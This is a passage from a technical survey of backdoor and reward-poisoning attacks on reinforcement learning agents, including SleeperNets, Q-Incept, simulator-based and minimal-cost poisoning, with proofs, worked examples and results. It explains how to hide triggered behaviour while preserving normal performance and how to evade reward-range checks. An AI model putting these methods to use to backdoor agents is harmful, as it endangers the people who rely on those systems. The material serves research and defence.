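*SleeperNets* starts from what the attacker wants and works back to the rewards. Write $\delta(s)$ for the triggered version of a normal state $s$, $\pi^+$ for a policy trained in $M'$, and $\pi$ for one trained in $M$. The attacker has two objectives:

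$$\max_{M'}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big], \qquad \min_{M'}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|V^{M}_{\pi^+}(s) - V^{M}_{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

The first is the probability of the target action in triggered states. The second compares the values of the two policies in each state of the clean task. If the delivery robot from the earlier examples learned to stop in a normal aisle, its value there would fall from 3.6 to 1. Its value at the dock would not change, so the average gap over the two states would be 1.3.

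The altered MDP contains every normal state and a triggered copy of each. The robot drives from the aisle to the dock as before, but with probability $\beta$ it observes "dock with sticker" on arrival. The rewards depend on whether the agent's present and next observations contain the trigger:

$$R' = \begin{cases} R(s,a,s') & \text{normal state to normal state} \\ R(s,a,s') - \gamma V(\delta(s')) + \gamma V(s') & \text{normal state to triggered state} \\ \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(x') & \text{triggered state to any state } x' \end{cases}$$

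Here $V$ is the value of the agent's current policy in $M'$, and $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. Rathbun and colleagues call this dynamic reward poisoning.

The term $-\gamma V(x')$ cancels the value of future rewards, so they don't affect the agent's choice in a triggered state. Suppose the target action is to stop and the robot sees the sticker in the aisle. Driving leads to the dock, which is worth 4, so the reward for driving is $0 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.6$. The robot then collects 4 at the dock, which is worth 3.6 after discounting, so the total for driving is zero. Stopping ends the episode, so there is no future value to cancel and the total is 1. Under the fixed rewards of $\pm 1$, driving was worth 2.6 and the robot drove. Here the penalty grows with the value of the next state. If a delivery were worth 40, the reward for driving would be $-36$.

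The two extra terms on the step from a normal state to a triggered one preserve normal behaviour. A robot that drives out of a normal aisle and finds a sticker at the dock will stop there, earning 1 instead of 4. Without compensation, driving would then be worth only 0.9, and a robot that met stickers often enough might learn to stop in the aisle. The altered reward for the drive adds $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 2.7$. Adding the 0.9 from stopping at the dock gives 3.6, which is what driving is worth when there is no sticker.

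Two lemmas state these effects in general. By the first, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there:

$$V(\delta(s)) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \delta(s))\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(x') + \gamma V(x')\big] = \pi(a^+ \mid \delta(s))$$

A robot that stops at half of the stickers therefore has a value of 0.5 in those states, whatever lies ahead.

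By the second lemma, every policy has the same value in $M'$ as in $M$ in every normal state. If the next state is triggered, the altered reward plus $\gamma V(\delta(s'))$ equals $R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')$, as though the trigger had not appeared. The normal states therefore obey the same Bellman equation in both environments, and that equation has only one solution. If the largest difference between two solutions in any state were $D$, the equation would limit the difference to $\gamma D$ in every state, which is possible only if $D = 0$ because $\gamma < 1$.

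The theorems follow directly. The value of a triggered state is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and a policy reaches 1 only by always taking the target action $a^+$. A policy is therefore optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes $a^+$ there. $M$ and $M'$ give every policy the same value in normal states, so a policy is optimal there in $M'$ if and only if it is optimal there in $M$. Any optimal policy for the altered environment therefore meets both of the attacker's objectives.

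### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs assume the strict separation of triggered and normal states described earlier. They also assume that the trigger function is invertible, so that each triggered observation corresponds to a single normal state. A sticker that covered the only sign distinguishing the aisle from the dock would violate this condition. Invertibility is probably the least troublesome assumption, because the attacker sees the true state before adding the trigger and doesn't need to recover it from the triggered observation.

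Textbook convergence results assume an MDP with fixed rewards, but the rewards in $M'$ depend on the agent's current policy and so change as it learns. The lemmas show that, whatever the current policy, the target action has a Q-value of 1 in triggered states and every other action has 0, while the Q-values in normal states match those in $M$. An agent that repeatedly evaluated its policy exactly and then improved it would therefore still arrive at the target policy. A neural network does neither step exactly, so the theorems establish which policy is optimal but don't guarantee that a given agent will learn it.

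The attacker doesn't know $V$ either, so Rathbun and colleagues let the attacker wait until an episode ends and estimate a state's value from the rewards that followed. Their attacker therefore changes stored records, whereas the attacker in *TrojDRL* has to decide at every step without knowing what comes next. Both attackers need access to the system on which the agent trains.

### Tests in six environments

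Rathbun and colleagues compared the attack with a version of *TrojDRL* without forced actions and a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one. The tests covered two Atari games, Breakout and Q*bert, as well as a racing game, merging on a highway, a simulated robot car that avoids obstacles, and bitcoin trading. The share of states the attacker could poison ranged from 0.005% to 0.5%. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and clean return is a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100%.

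| Environment | Target action: SleeperNets | Target action: TrojDRL | Target action: BadRL | Clean return: SleeperNets | Clean return: TrojDRL | Clean return: BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 26.6% | 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
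| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fixed rewards did almost as well as dynamic ones in the two Atari games, the kind of task Kiourti and colleagues designed them for. They did worst in Car Racing, where the agent took the target action only 73% of the time and lost almost three quarters of its clean return. The clean returns for Safety Car deserve less weight because the standard deviation for SleeperNets was 25 percentage points, larger than its lead over the other attacks.

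Another test varied how much of the estimated future value the attacker cancelled. In Car Racing, the agent took the target action in 100% of triggered states with full cancellation, 74% with half, and 22% with none. In Breakout and Safety Car, the success rate was 100% even without cancellation. On the highway task, SleeperNets came close to 100% without cancellation at $c = 20$, while TrojDRL reached only 57% at $c = 40$. Something other than cancellation must explain that gap, perhaps the compensation on the step before the trigger. The theory explains the Car Racing result well but the others less well.

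### Keeping rewards within their natural range

The delivery robot's true rewards lie between 0 and 4, but SleeperNets gives it $-3.6$ for driving past a sticker. Rathbun and colleagues name this as the attack's main limitation, since the altered rewards can grow without bound and a victim could look for outliers. SleeperNets also does not minimise the size of its changes. In the aisle, stopping is behind by 2.6, so a change slightly larger than that would be enough. Zhang and colleagues seek such smaller changes by minimising reward distortion.

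Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, turn the limitation into an objection to earlier attacks. A simple check that flags any reward below the environment's minimum or above its maximum would catch SleeperNets with no false alarms. In Q*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, the earlier attacks produced rewards as low as $-5$ and as high as $+6$. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range as a matter of routine, which can erase the attack without anyone suspecting one. They therefore require the altered rewards to stay within the true limits:

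$$\inf R \;\le\; R' \;\le\; \sup R$$

The idea is older than they suggest, because Kiourti and colleagues had already asked that altered rewards stay in the normal range. Their rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ fit a range from $-1$ to $1$, but if the range starts at $0$, the attacker cannot impose a negative reward.

A small example shows how restrictive the bound is. From Start, the target action ends the episode with no reward, and the other action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Rewards must stay between 0 and 1, so in the triggered version of Start the attacker can at most give a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for the other. The target action then has a value of 1, while the other has a value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training does not help, because it changes how often the agent tries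 the action but not the action's value. This is one case of a wider limit on what an agent can learn from bounded reward changes.

The inception attack instead changes what appears to follow the target action. In its altered MDP, an agent that takes $a^+$ in a triggered state moves on as if it had taken the best action available:

$$\phi(\delta(s), a) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{a'} Q(s,a') & \text{if } a = a^+ \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

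In the altered training environment, if the delivery robot stops at a sticker in the aisle, it is moved to the dock, where it is about to earn a reward of 4. Stopping therefore appears to be worth at least 3.6. A real attacker cannot move the robot this way, so they edit the stored records instead, changing a step on which the robot drove and did well into one on which it saw a sticker and stopped. The agent learns to expect stopping to lead to a high reward, but at deployment that reward does not follow.

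The attacker also adds whatever bonus or penalty the bounds allow. Let $L$ and $U$ be the lowest and highest true rewards, $r$ the true reward for this step and $\hat r$ the reward for the step before. The altered reward is

$$\tau = \begin{cases} \min\left[r + \dfrac{\hat r - L}{\gamma},\; U\right] & \text{if } a = a^+ \\[2ex] \max\left[r - \dfrac{U - \hat r}{\gamma},\; L\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

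The size of the bonus depends on the previous reward because the attacker has to hide the bonus from normal states. A bonus of $b$ raises the value of the previous state by $\gamma b$, so the attacker subtracts $\gamma b$ from the previous reward. That reward can fall by only $\hat r - L$ before it reaches the minimum, $L$. If the previous reward was 0.9, $L$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the bonus can be at most 1. The penalty is limited for the same reason.

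In the example with Start, the target action now earns a bonus of 1 and leads to the state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Its value is 10, and the other action's value is 9. More generally, Rathbun and colleagues prove that the target action has the highest Q-value in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows. They also prove that a policy is optimal in normal states of $M'$ if and only if it is optimal in $M$. Redirecting the target action never lowers a policy's value, and it cannot improve on a policy that already acts optimally, so the best achievable value stays the same.

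The proof about the target action ignores the cut-offs at $L$ and $U$. Without them, the target action always leads by at least $(U-L)/\gamma$. The result still holds with them, because they never push the target action's reward below its true level or another action's reward above its own true level. But the lead can then shrink to zero if another action is equally good in the long run, so the theorem should allow for ties.

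The attack used in the experiments, Q-Incept, differs from the one in the theorems. The attacker has to use the agent's own experience to estimate which actions are best, and it moves rewards to the lowest or highest value seen so far. Rathbun and colleagues tested it in seven environments, including CAGE-2, a simulation of defending a computer network, and required all the attacks to stay within the reward bounds. The first column below gives the success of SleeperNets without those bounds, taken from *SleeperNets* for the two driving tasks and from *Beware Untrusted Simulators* for the Atari games.

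| Environment | SleeperNets, unbounded | SleeperNets, bounded | TrojDRL, bounded | Q-Incept, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Frogger | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 100% |
| Pacman | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 100% |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Highway Merge | 100% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 61.6% |
| CAGE-2 | not tested | 0.1% | 5.6% | 93.2% |

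The drop in Highway Merge stands out because the bounded attacks could poison 10% of steps there, compared with 0.5% in the earlier test. Rewards in that task are always positive, so the attacker cannot penalise an agent for ignoring the trigger. The bounds barely affect the results in Breakout, probably because a player can often do nothing for several steps without harm. They do not always reduce the result in Frogger to zero, since bounded SleeperNets reached 45.9% there when it poisoned fewer steps.

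The attack's success seems to depend on altering the recorded actions. When Rathbun and colleagues left that part out in CAGE-2, the success rate fell below 5%. The attack can still be unreliable when fewer steps are poisoned. In Pacman, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average success rate was 60.1% with a standard deviation of 46 points, so the attack worked in some training runs and largely failed in others. The agents' average clean score was also lower than with SleeperNets, 457 against 585.

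A defender who checks only the range of rewards would therefore miss this attack. But the edited records list a stop where the agent actually drove, so they would not match an independent log of the commands sent to the robot.

### An attacker with no access to rewards

The simulator attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* does not change the reward function, so its altered MDP differs from the original only in what the agent observes and what happens after each action. Besides normal and triggered states, the altered MDP contains what Rathbun and colleagues call dazed states, in which the agent's chosen actions have no effect. If the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, the simulator instead executes the action the agent would have chosen without the trigger, then continues normally. If the agent takes any other action, the simulator replaces that action and the ones after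 it with random actions until it returns control to the agent.

Suppose the delivery robot sees the sticker in the aisle and the target action is to stop. If it stops, the simulator drives it to the dock as usual, and its choice is worth 3.6. If it drives, the simulator picks at random between stopping, worth 1, and driving to the dock. At the dock it again picks at random, this time between rewards of 1 and 4, for an average of 2.5. Ignoring the sticker is therefore worth

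$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2.5 = 1.625$$

The robot learns to stop. Each reward is the true reward for what happened in the simulator, so clipping rewards or searching them for outliers would not reveal the attack.

This only works if random actions do worse than sensible ones. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state, it has a higher value than choosing the next action at random. They assume that for any other policy, there is a reasonable one that does better in every state. The assumption can fail at a junction where two routes are equally good. They argue that the attack would probably still work there if the agent later reaches states where random actions do harm.

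Under this assumption they prove that any optimal policy in $M'$ always takes the target action in triggered states and is also optimal in $M$ for every normal state. The first part is slightly too strong for continuous actions. The simulator accepts any action within a distance $\tau$ of the target, so an optimal policy need not match the target exactly, and the argument supports only an error of at most $\tau$.

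Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on three simulated robots with continuous actions, counting an action as a success if it came within 0.2 of the target action. The agents succeeded in 92.4% of triggered states for Half Cheetah, 94.1% for Hopper and 98.5% for Reacher, a robot arm, with little or no loss of clean return. The researchers also adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous actions. These versions succeeded in at most 65.5% and 7.5% of triggered states respectively, though better adaptations might narrow the gap. The trigger was an extra number attached to each observation, which guarantees that triggered and normal states never overlap, but this isn't guaranteed with real camera images.

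The attack also worked with different learning algorithms, though not equally well. With TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, its success rate on the same three robots was at least 99.5%. With DQN, which learns Q-values directly, the rate was 96.5% in Q*bert but 74.1% in Breakout at the same poisoning rate.

On the four Atari games, the simulator attack reached between 97.6% and 99.9%, close to the attacks that can read and change rewards. Rathbun and colleagues also claim a clear advantage in clean return, but their comparison with Q-Incept is doubtful. The returns they list for Q-Incept at a poisoning rate of 0.3% are identical to those that *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks* reports for rates of 0.1% or less. For Pacman at 0.3%, the earlier paper reports a Q-Incept return of 583, almost the same as the simulator attack's 592.

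They also trained two image-based agents in simulation and transferred them to physical robots. One had to wait for another robot before crossing an intersection, and the other had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung in front of the camera. In simulation, the agents took the target action in 92.3% and 93.2% of triggered states. In the physical demonstrations, the first robot drove into the robot it should have waited for, and the second spun round, hit a wall and dropped the ball. This shows that such a backdoor can still work after transfer from simulation to hardware, but a few filmed runs cannot establish how often it does.

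The drawback for the attacker is that the simulator sometimes does not carry out the agent's chosen actions. In Half Cheetah, the agent spent 2% of all training steps in dazed states, twice the 1% in which the trigger appeared. In the Atari games, the share of steps in dazed states was at most 0.23%. This share depends partly on how quickly the agent finds the target action, which takes longer when actions are continuous.

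### Consistency up to a small error

The attacks so far preserve the value of normal states exactly if the attacker knows the values or the best actions exactly, but some error remains if the attacker has to estimate them. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) addresses this with an attack called SpecDRL. It places the trigger in directions to which the agent's observations are least sensitive and poisons the steps with the most influence on learning. Its "Bellman-consistent" reward changes keep value functions consistent to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ and bound the shift in the agent's overall return.

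A general property of the Bellman equation shows why the tolerance has to be small. If the equation for each normal state is off by at most $\epsilon$, the errors add up over future steps, and the value of a fixed policy can shift by at most

$$\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the shift is at most 0.1 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 1 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Both are too small to change the best action for the delivery robot, which gains 2.6 by driving instead of stopping in the aisle. But if the values of the two best actions differed by only 0.05, either shift might change which one is best, and the agent could then behave differently from a clean one even though its return had hardly changed.

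SpecDRL achieved close to 100% success in 12 Atari games and maintained performance on the normal task. The success rate alone is weak evidence for the new reward rule, because fixed rewards had already reached 99% to 100% success in six Atari games in 2019. Tasks such as Car Racing and Highway Merge, where fixed rewards failed, would be a harder test.

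## The smallest reward change that teaches a chosen policy

SleeperNets makes the attacker's policy optimal, but often changes rewards more than it needs to. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest change that is enough. (This is a different Ma from the one who worked on *UNIDOOR*.) Their model has no trigger. The attacker picks one target policy, $\pi^\dagger$, and tampers with a fixed data set so that an agent trained on it learns that policy. Zhang and colleagues later created a backdoor by also applying the same constraints to triggered states.

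### Poisoning a fixed data set

Each record in the data set gives a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Before the agent learns from these records, the attacker can change the rewards by any amount but leaves the states and actions unchanged. The agent then estimates the transition probabilities by maximum likelihood and the rewards by least squares, and computes the best policy for the estimated environment.

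Write $r^0$ for the list of original rewards, $r$ for the altered list, and $\hat P$ and $\hat R$ for the agent's estimates. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{r,\,\hat R}\; \|r - r^0\|_\alpha$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat R = \arg\min_R \sum_t \big(r_t - R(s_t,a_t)\big)^2$$

$$\{\pi^\dagger\} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P} \sum_{\tau} \gamma^\tau \hat R(s_\tau, \pi(s_\tau))$$

The first line measures how much the attacker changes the rewards. It adds up the sizes of the changes when $\alpha = 1$, takes the square root of the sum of their squares when $\alpha = 2$, and counts only the largest when $\alpha = \infty$. Changing two rewards by 3 and 4 therefore gives a total of 7, 5 or 4, respectively. The next line gives the rewards the agent will infer from the altered records. The last line requires $\pi^\dagger$ to be the only best policy in the estimated environment.

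This is a bi-level problem, meaning an optimisation problem with a second one among its constraints. The attacker minimises the change to the rewards, but must predict the result of the agent's own optimisation to know whether the attack works.

### Why the target action needs a margin

The problem becomes much simpler when there are few enough states and actions to list in a table. The least-squares estimate of a reward is then the average of the recorded rewards for that state and action. The requirement on the policy becomes a condition on Q-values, $Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) > Q(s,a)$, for every state $s$ and every other action $a$.

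Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two states, A and B, and two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1, and moving to the other state gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the data set has one record for each of the four state-action pairs. Staying forever has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Moving once and then staying has a value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so an agent trained on the clean data always stays. The attacker wants the agent to always move.

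Suppose the attacker cuts both rewards for staying to 0.5 and raises both rewards for moving to 0.5. With $\alpha = 2$ this change has size 1, but it ties the two actions, so the agent may learn either. A change of size 1.01 can break the tie in favour of moving, and so can one of size 1.001. Any size above 1 can be reduced slightly and still work, so no smallest successful change exists. This is because the strict inequality defines an open set, which excludes its boundary, and the change of size 1 lies on that boundary.

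Ma and colleagues therefore require the target action to lead by a fixed margin $\epsilon > 0$. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of records for action $a$ in state $s$. The tabular problem is

$$\min_{r,\,\hat R,\,Q}\; \|r - r^0\|_\alpha$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat R(s,a) = \frac{1}{n(s,a)} \sum_{t:\,(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)} r_t$$

$$Q(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s'))\, \hat P(s' \mid s,a) + \hat R(s,a)$$

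$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

The set of permitted Q-values now includes its boundary, so a smallest reward change exists. The margin makes this change larger. In the two-state example its size is $1 + \epsilon$, so with a margin of 1, half of the change serves only to create the margin. The margin also gives the attacker some protection against imprecise learning, because an agent whose Q-values are each off by less than $\epsilon/2$ will still choose the target action.

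### Why the problem becomes convex

The Bellman equation for an optimal policy normally contains a maximum, because the value of the next state is the highest Q-value available there. That maximum makes the problem hard to solve, because the average of two valid solutions may not be valid. In the two-state example, rewards of 1 for staying and 0 for moving give Q-values of 10 and 9. Swapping the rewards swaps the Q-values. Averaging these two solutions gives rewards of 0.5 and Q-values of 9.5 for both actions. But an agent that earns 0.5 at every step has a true value of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, so the averaged Q-values don't satisfy the equation.

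The margin in the attacker's problem guarantees that the target action has the highest Q-value in every state, so Ma and colleagues can replace the maximum with $Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$, as in the equation above. Every constraint is then linear, which makes the set of valid solutions convex: the average of any two is also valid. The objective is convex too, as long as $\alpha \ge 1$. In a convex problem, a solution that no small adjustment can improve is the best one overall, so standard software can find the smallest reward change.

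### The cheapest attack in the two-state example

The margin here is 1 and $\alpha$ is 2. A and B have the same value under the target policy, so the two Q-values in each state differ only by their rewards. The reward for moving starts 1 below the reward for staying and must end 1 above it, a shift of 2 in each state. Squaring penalises large changes, so the smallest overall change splits the shift evenly, lowering the reward for staying from 1 to 0 and raising the reward for moving from 0 to 1. The four changes of 1 have a combined size of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The Q-values are then 10 for moving and 9 for staying.

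The altered rewards are still between 0 and 1, so the range check that detects SleeperNets would not flag them. Someone who knew that staying should be rewarded would notice immediately, because all four records are wrong.

The best attack can depend on how the size of the reward change is measured. Raising both movement rewards to 2 and leaving the rewards for staying unchanged gives a change of size $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ when $\alpha = 2$. When $\alpha = 1$, the size is 4, the same as for the even split, but this attack alters two records instead of four.

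The earlier warehouse attack raised one reward by 3.1 to make the robot stop at the dock but not in the aisle. Splitting the change between two rewards also makes this attack smaller. Raising the reward for stopping at the dock from 1 to 2.55 and cutting the reward for driving there from 4 to 2.45 gives the same margin of 0.1, but reduces the Euclidean norm of the change from 3.1 to 2.19. The robot still drives in the aisle, because driving there is worth about 2.3 and stopping is worth only 1.

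If a state and action appear in several records, the agent averages their rewards. Ma and colleagues prove that shifting all of these rewards by the same amount is always among the smallest changes that produce a given average. To raise the average of four rewards by 1, the attacker can change each by 1, which is a change of size 2 when $\alpha = 2$, or change a single one by 4, which is a change of size 4.

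### Any policy can be taught

It's not obvious from the constraints that a solution always exists, since changing one reward affects Q-values elsewhere. Ma and colleagues prove that it does by working backwards. They choose the Q-values first and then use the Bellman equation to find the rewards that produce them:

$$\hat R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s'))$$

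Give the target action a Q-value of $\epsilon$ in every state, and every other action a Q-value of 0. The margin holds by design. Every state is then worth $\epsilon$ under the target policy, so whatever the agent does, the future contributes $\gamma\epsilon$. The rewards must be

$$\hat R(s,a) = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon & \text{if } a = \pi^\dagger(s) \\ -\gamma\,\epsilon & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

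In the two-state example, this means rewards of 0.1 for moving and $-0.9$ for staying. An agent that always moves collects $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. If it stays once and always moves after that, it gets $-0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. The agent therefore learns to move, but the reward change has size 2.69 instead of 2.

The proof holds for any transition probabilities and any target policy, provided that every state and action appears at least once in the data. It also assumes that the attacker can set each reward separately and without limits. When many states and actions share a few reward parameters, a suitable change may not exist, as *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) shows for linear MDPs.

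In a review that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer thought it "pretty obvious" that someone with full control over the rewards can produce any policy. The proof is short, which tends to support this view, but it is less obvious how large the reward change has to be.

### How much the attack must cost

Ma and colleagues bound the cost using a quantity that anyone can compute from the clean data. Let $Q^0$ be the Q-values of the best policy on that data. In each state, take the highest Q-value among the other actions, subtract that of the target action, and add $\epsilon$. The largest result over all states, or zero if none is positive, is the gap $G$ that the attacker has to close. With $N$ records in total and at least $n_{\min}$ for each state and action, the minimum cost $C$ satisfies

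$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,G\,n_{\min}^{1/\alpha} \;\le\; C \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,G\,N^{1/\alpha}$$

In the two-state example, $G = 10 - 9 + 1 = 2$, $n_{\min} = 1$ and $N = 4$. The lower bound is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.1$ and the upper bound is $0.5 \times 1.9 \times 2 \times 2 = 3.8$. The actual cost of 2 lies between them, but the upper bound is 38 times the lower one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost would still be 2, but the bounds would widen to 0.01 and 3.98.

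The upper bound comes from an attack that raises every target action's Q-value by $G/2$, lowers all the others by $G/2$, and computes the rewards from these Q-values as before. Each reward changes by at most $(1+\gamma)G/2$. In the two-state example that limit is 1.9, but the rewards change by only 1, because the value of each state stays at 10. This is the smallest reward change that works in the example, and the bound overestimates it.

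The lower bound comes from the state where the gap is largest. There, either the target action's Q-value must rise by at least $G/2$, or the Q-value of the best other action must fall by at least $G/2$. As with the errors in SpecDRL, reward changes add up over future steps, so if no reward changes by more than $x$, no Q-value can change by more than $x/(1-\gamma)$. At least one reward must therefore change by $(1-\gamma)G/2$ or more.

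The reward change can be this small if it repeats at every step. Suppose a robot chooses once between two endless loops, one of which gives a reward of 0 per step and the other 1. Entering either loop gives no reward, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the choices are worth 0 and 9. The attacker wants the robot to prefer the loop with reward 0 by a margin of 1, so $G = 10$. The attacker adds 0.5 to every reward for that choice, including the reward for entering the loop, and subtracts 0.5 from every reward for the other choice. The choices are then worth 5 and 4. The largest change to any reward is 0.5, which equals the lower bound when $\alpha = \infty$.

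*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar result for agents that learn from costs instead of rewards. Falsified costs within a certain radius of the true costs cannot teach the target policy. The radius is $1-\gamma$ times the distance from the true Q-values to the nearest ones that favour the target. In the two-state example, the nearest such point is the tie at 9.5, which is 0.5 away, measured by the largest difference. The radius is therefore 0.05, which is also the lower bound of Ma and colleagues for $\alpha = \infty$ as the margin shrinks to zero.

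The total cost also grows with the size of the data set, but the change to each record gets no larger. If each of the four records appeared 100 times, the attacker would have to change 400 rewards by 1 each, at a total cost of 20 when $\alpha = 2$.

### Reward changes that teach nothing new

Changing rewards does not always change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a technique called reward shaping, which engineers use to help an agent learn the same policy faster. They choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and add the following term to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$:

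$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a series of steps, the discounted potentials cancel in pairs. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so $\Phi(s_1)$ drops out. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses this cancellation in a short proof. Over an endless run with bounded potentials, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no policy can affect the starting state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each new optimal Q-value as $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the ranking of those actions cannot change.

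Ma and colleagues shaped the rewards in the two-state data with a potential of 10 in both states, which changed each reward by $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$. The table compares the result with the two attacks above, measuring cost with $\alpha = 2$.

| Version of the data | Reward: stay | Reward: move | Q-value: stay | Q-value: move | Cost | Agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | Stay |
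| Cheapest attack | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 | Move |
| Attack from the feasibility proof | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2.69 | Move |
| Shaped | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Stay |

Shaping and the smallest attack both change every reward by exactly 1, but only the attack changes what the agent learns. Much larger changes can also be harmless. With a potential of 0 in A and 10 in B, the reward for moving from A to B is 9, while the reward for staying in A is still 1. The agent still stays in A, because in B it would now receive 0 for staying and $-10$ for moving back. Together, these changes have a size of about 13.5, compared with 2 for the attack. Reward distortion is therefore a poor measure of how much a policy will change, although it can still show that someone altered the data.

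The two attacks in the table also differ only by shaping. A potential of 9 in both states subtracts 0.9 from each reward, which turns the attack with the smallest reward change into the attack from the feasibility proof. The minimisation removes the part of the change that does not affect the policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards other than shaping and rescaling by a positive constant alters the best policy in some environment, though not necessarily in the one at hand.

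### Two mazes and a vehicle

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on two small mazes, with $\alpha = 2$ and a margin of 0.1. In the first maze, the reward is $-1$ for stepping onto a white cell, $-10$ for stepping onto a grey cell, and 2 for reaching the goal. The attacker wanted the agent to take a shorter route through the grey cells. Outside that route, the target policy matched the policy the agent would learn from clean data. The smallest successful change to the rewards had size 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards, measured the same way. It raised rewards along the attacker's route and lowered them along the original one, with larger changes near the start.

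The largest single change, 2.139, was at the goal, where the agent stays forever and originally received no further reward. With $\alpha = 1$, the smallest attack changed only the reward for "go up" at the goal, raising it by 3.27. The agent can then collect that amount repeatedly, so reaching the goal early is worth crossing two grey cells. This attack probably would not work on an agent whose training ends at the goal, as it does in many tasks, because the agent would never collect the extra reward.

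The second maze has a nearby goal worth 1 and a more distant one worth 2. Each step subtracts 1, so the agent normally goes to the nearer goal. Sending it to the farther goal took a reward change of size 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. With $\alpha = 1$, the attack changed 12 of 124 rewards.

The vehicle experiment uses a standard controller, the linear quadratic regulator. It assumes that the vehicle's position and velocity respond linearly to force, and that the penalty at each step is a quadratic function of the state and the force. The best force is then a linear function of position and velocity. The clean data set contained 400 steps of a vehicle driven by random forces, and a controller trained on it steers the vehicle to $(0,0)$. The attacker wanted the vehicle to stop at $(0,1)$.

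This controller can only learn linear rules that are optimal for some quadratic penalty, so the attacker must choose a target policy of that kind. Ma and colleagues used the rule that is optimal for a penalty on being away from $(0,1)$. The full problem is difficult to solve, so they solved a stricter convex version, which may overstate the smallest change needed. The controller learned the target rule after a reward change of size 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. The typical change per record was about 0.04, and the typical reward was about 5.6. With $\alpha = 1$, changing 10 of the 400 rewards was enough.

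Almost the only difference between the target rule and the clean one is a constant push of 1.35 in one direction, so the vehicle drives in much the same way but stops somewhere else. The experiment shows that a small distortion can have a serious effect, but not that a distortion this small could teach more complicated behaviour.

Comparing the cost with the size of the rewards can also be misleading because, as the same NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio but not the policy. In the two-state example, the attack has a cost of 2 and the rewards have a size of 1.41, a ratio of 141%. Adding 10 to every reward cuts the ratio to 9.5%, although the attack is the same. In the second maze, nearly every reward is the same $-1$ per step, which accounts for much of the 11.09. The reviewer suggested dividing the cost by the spread of the rewards around their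 average, which adding a constant does not change.

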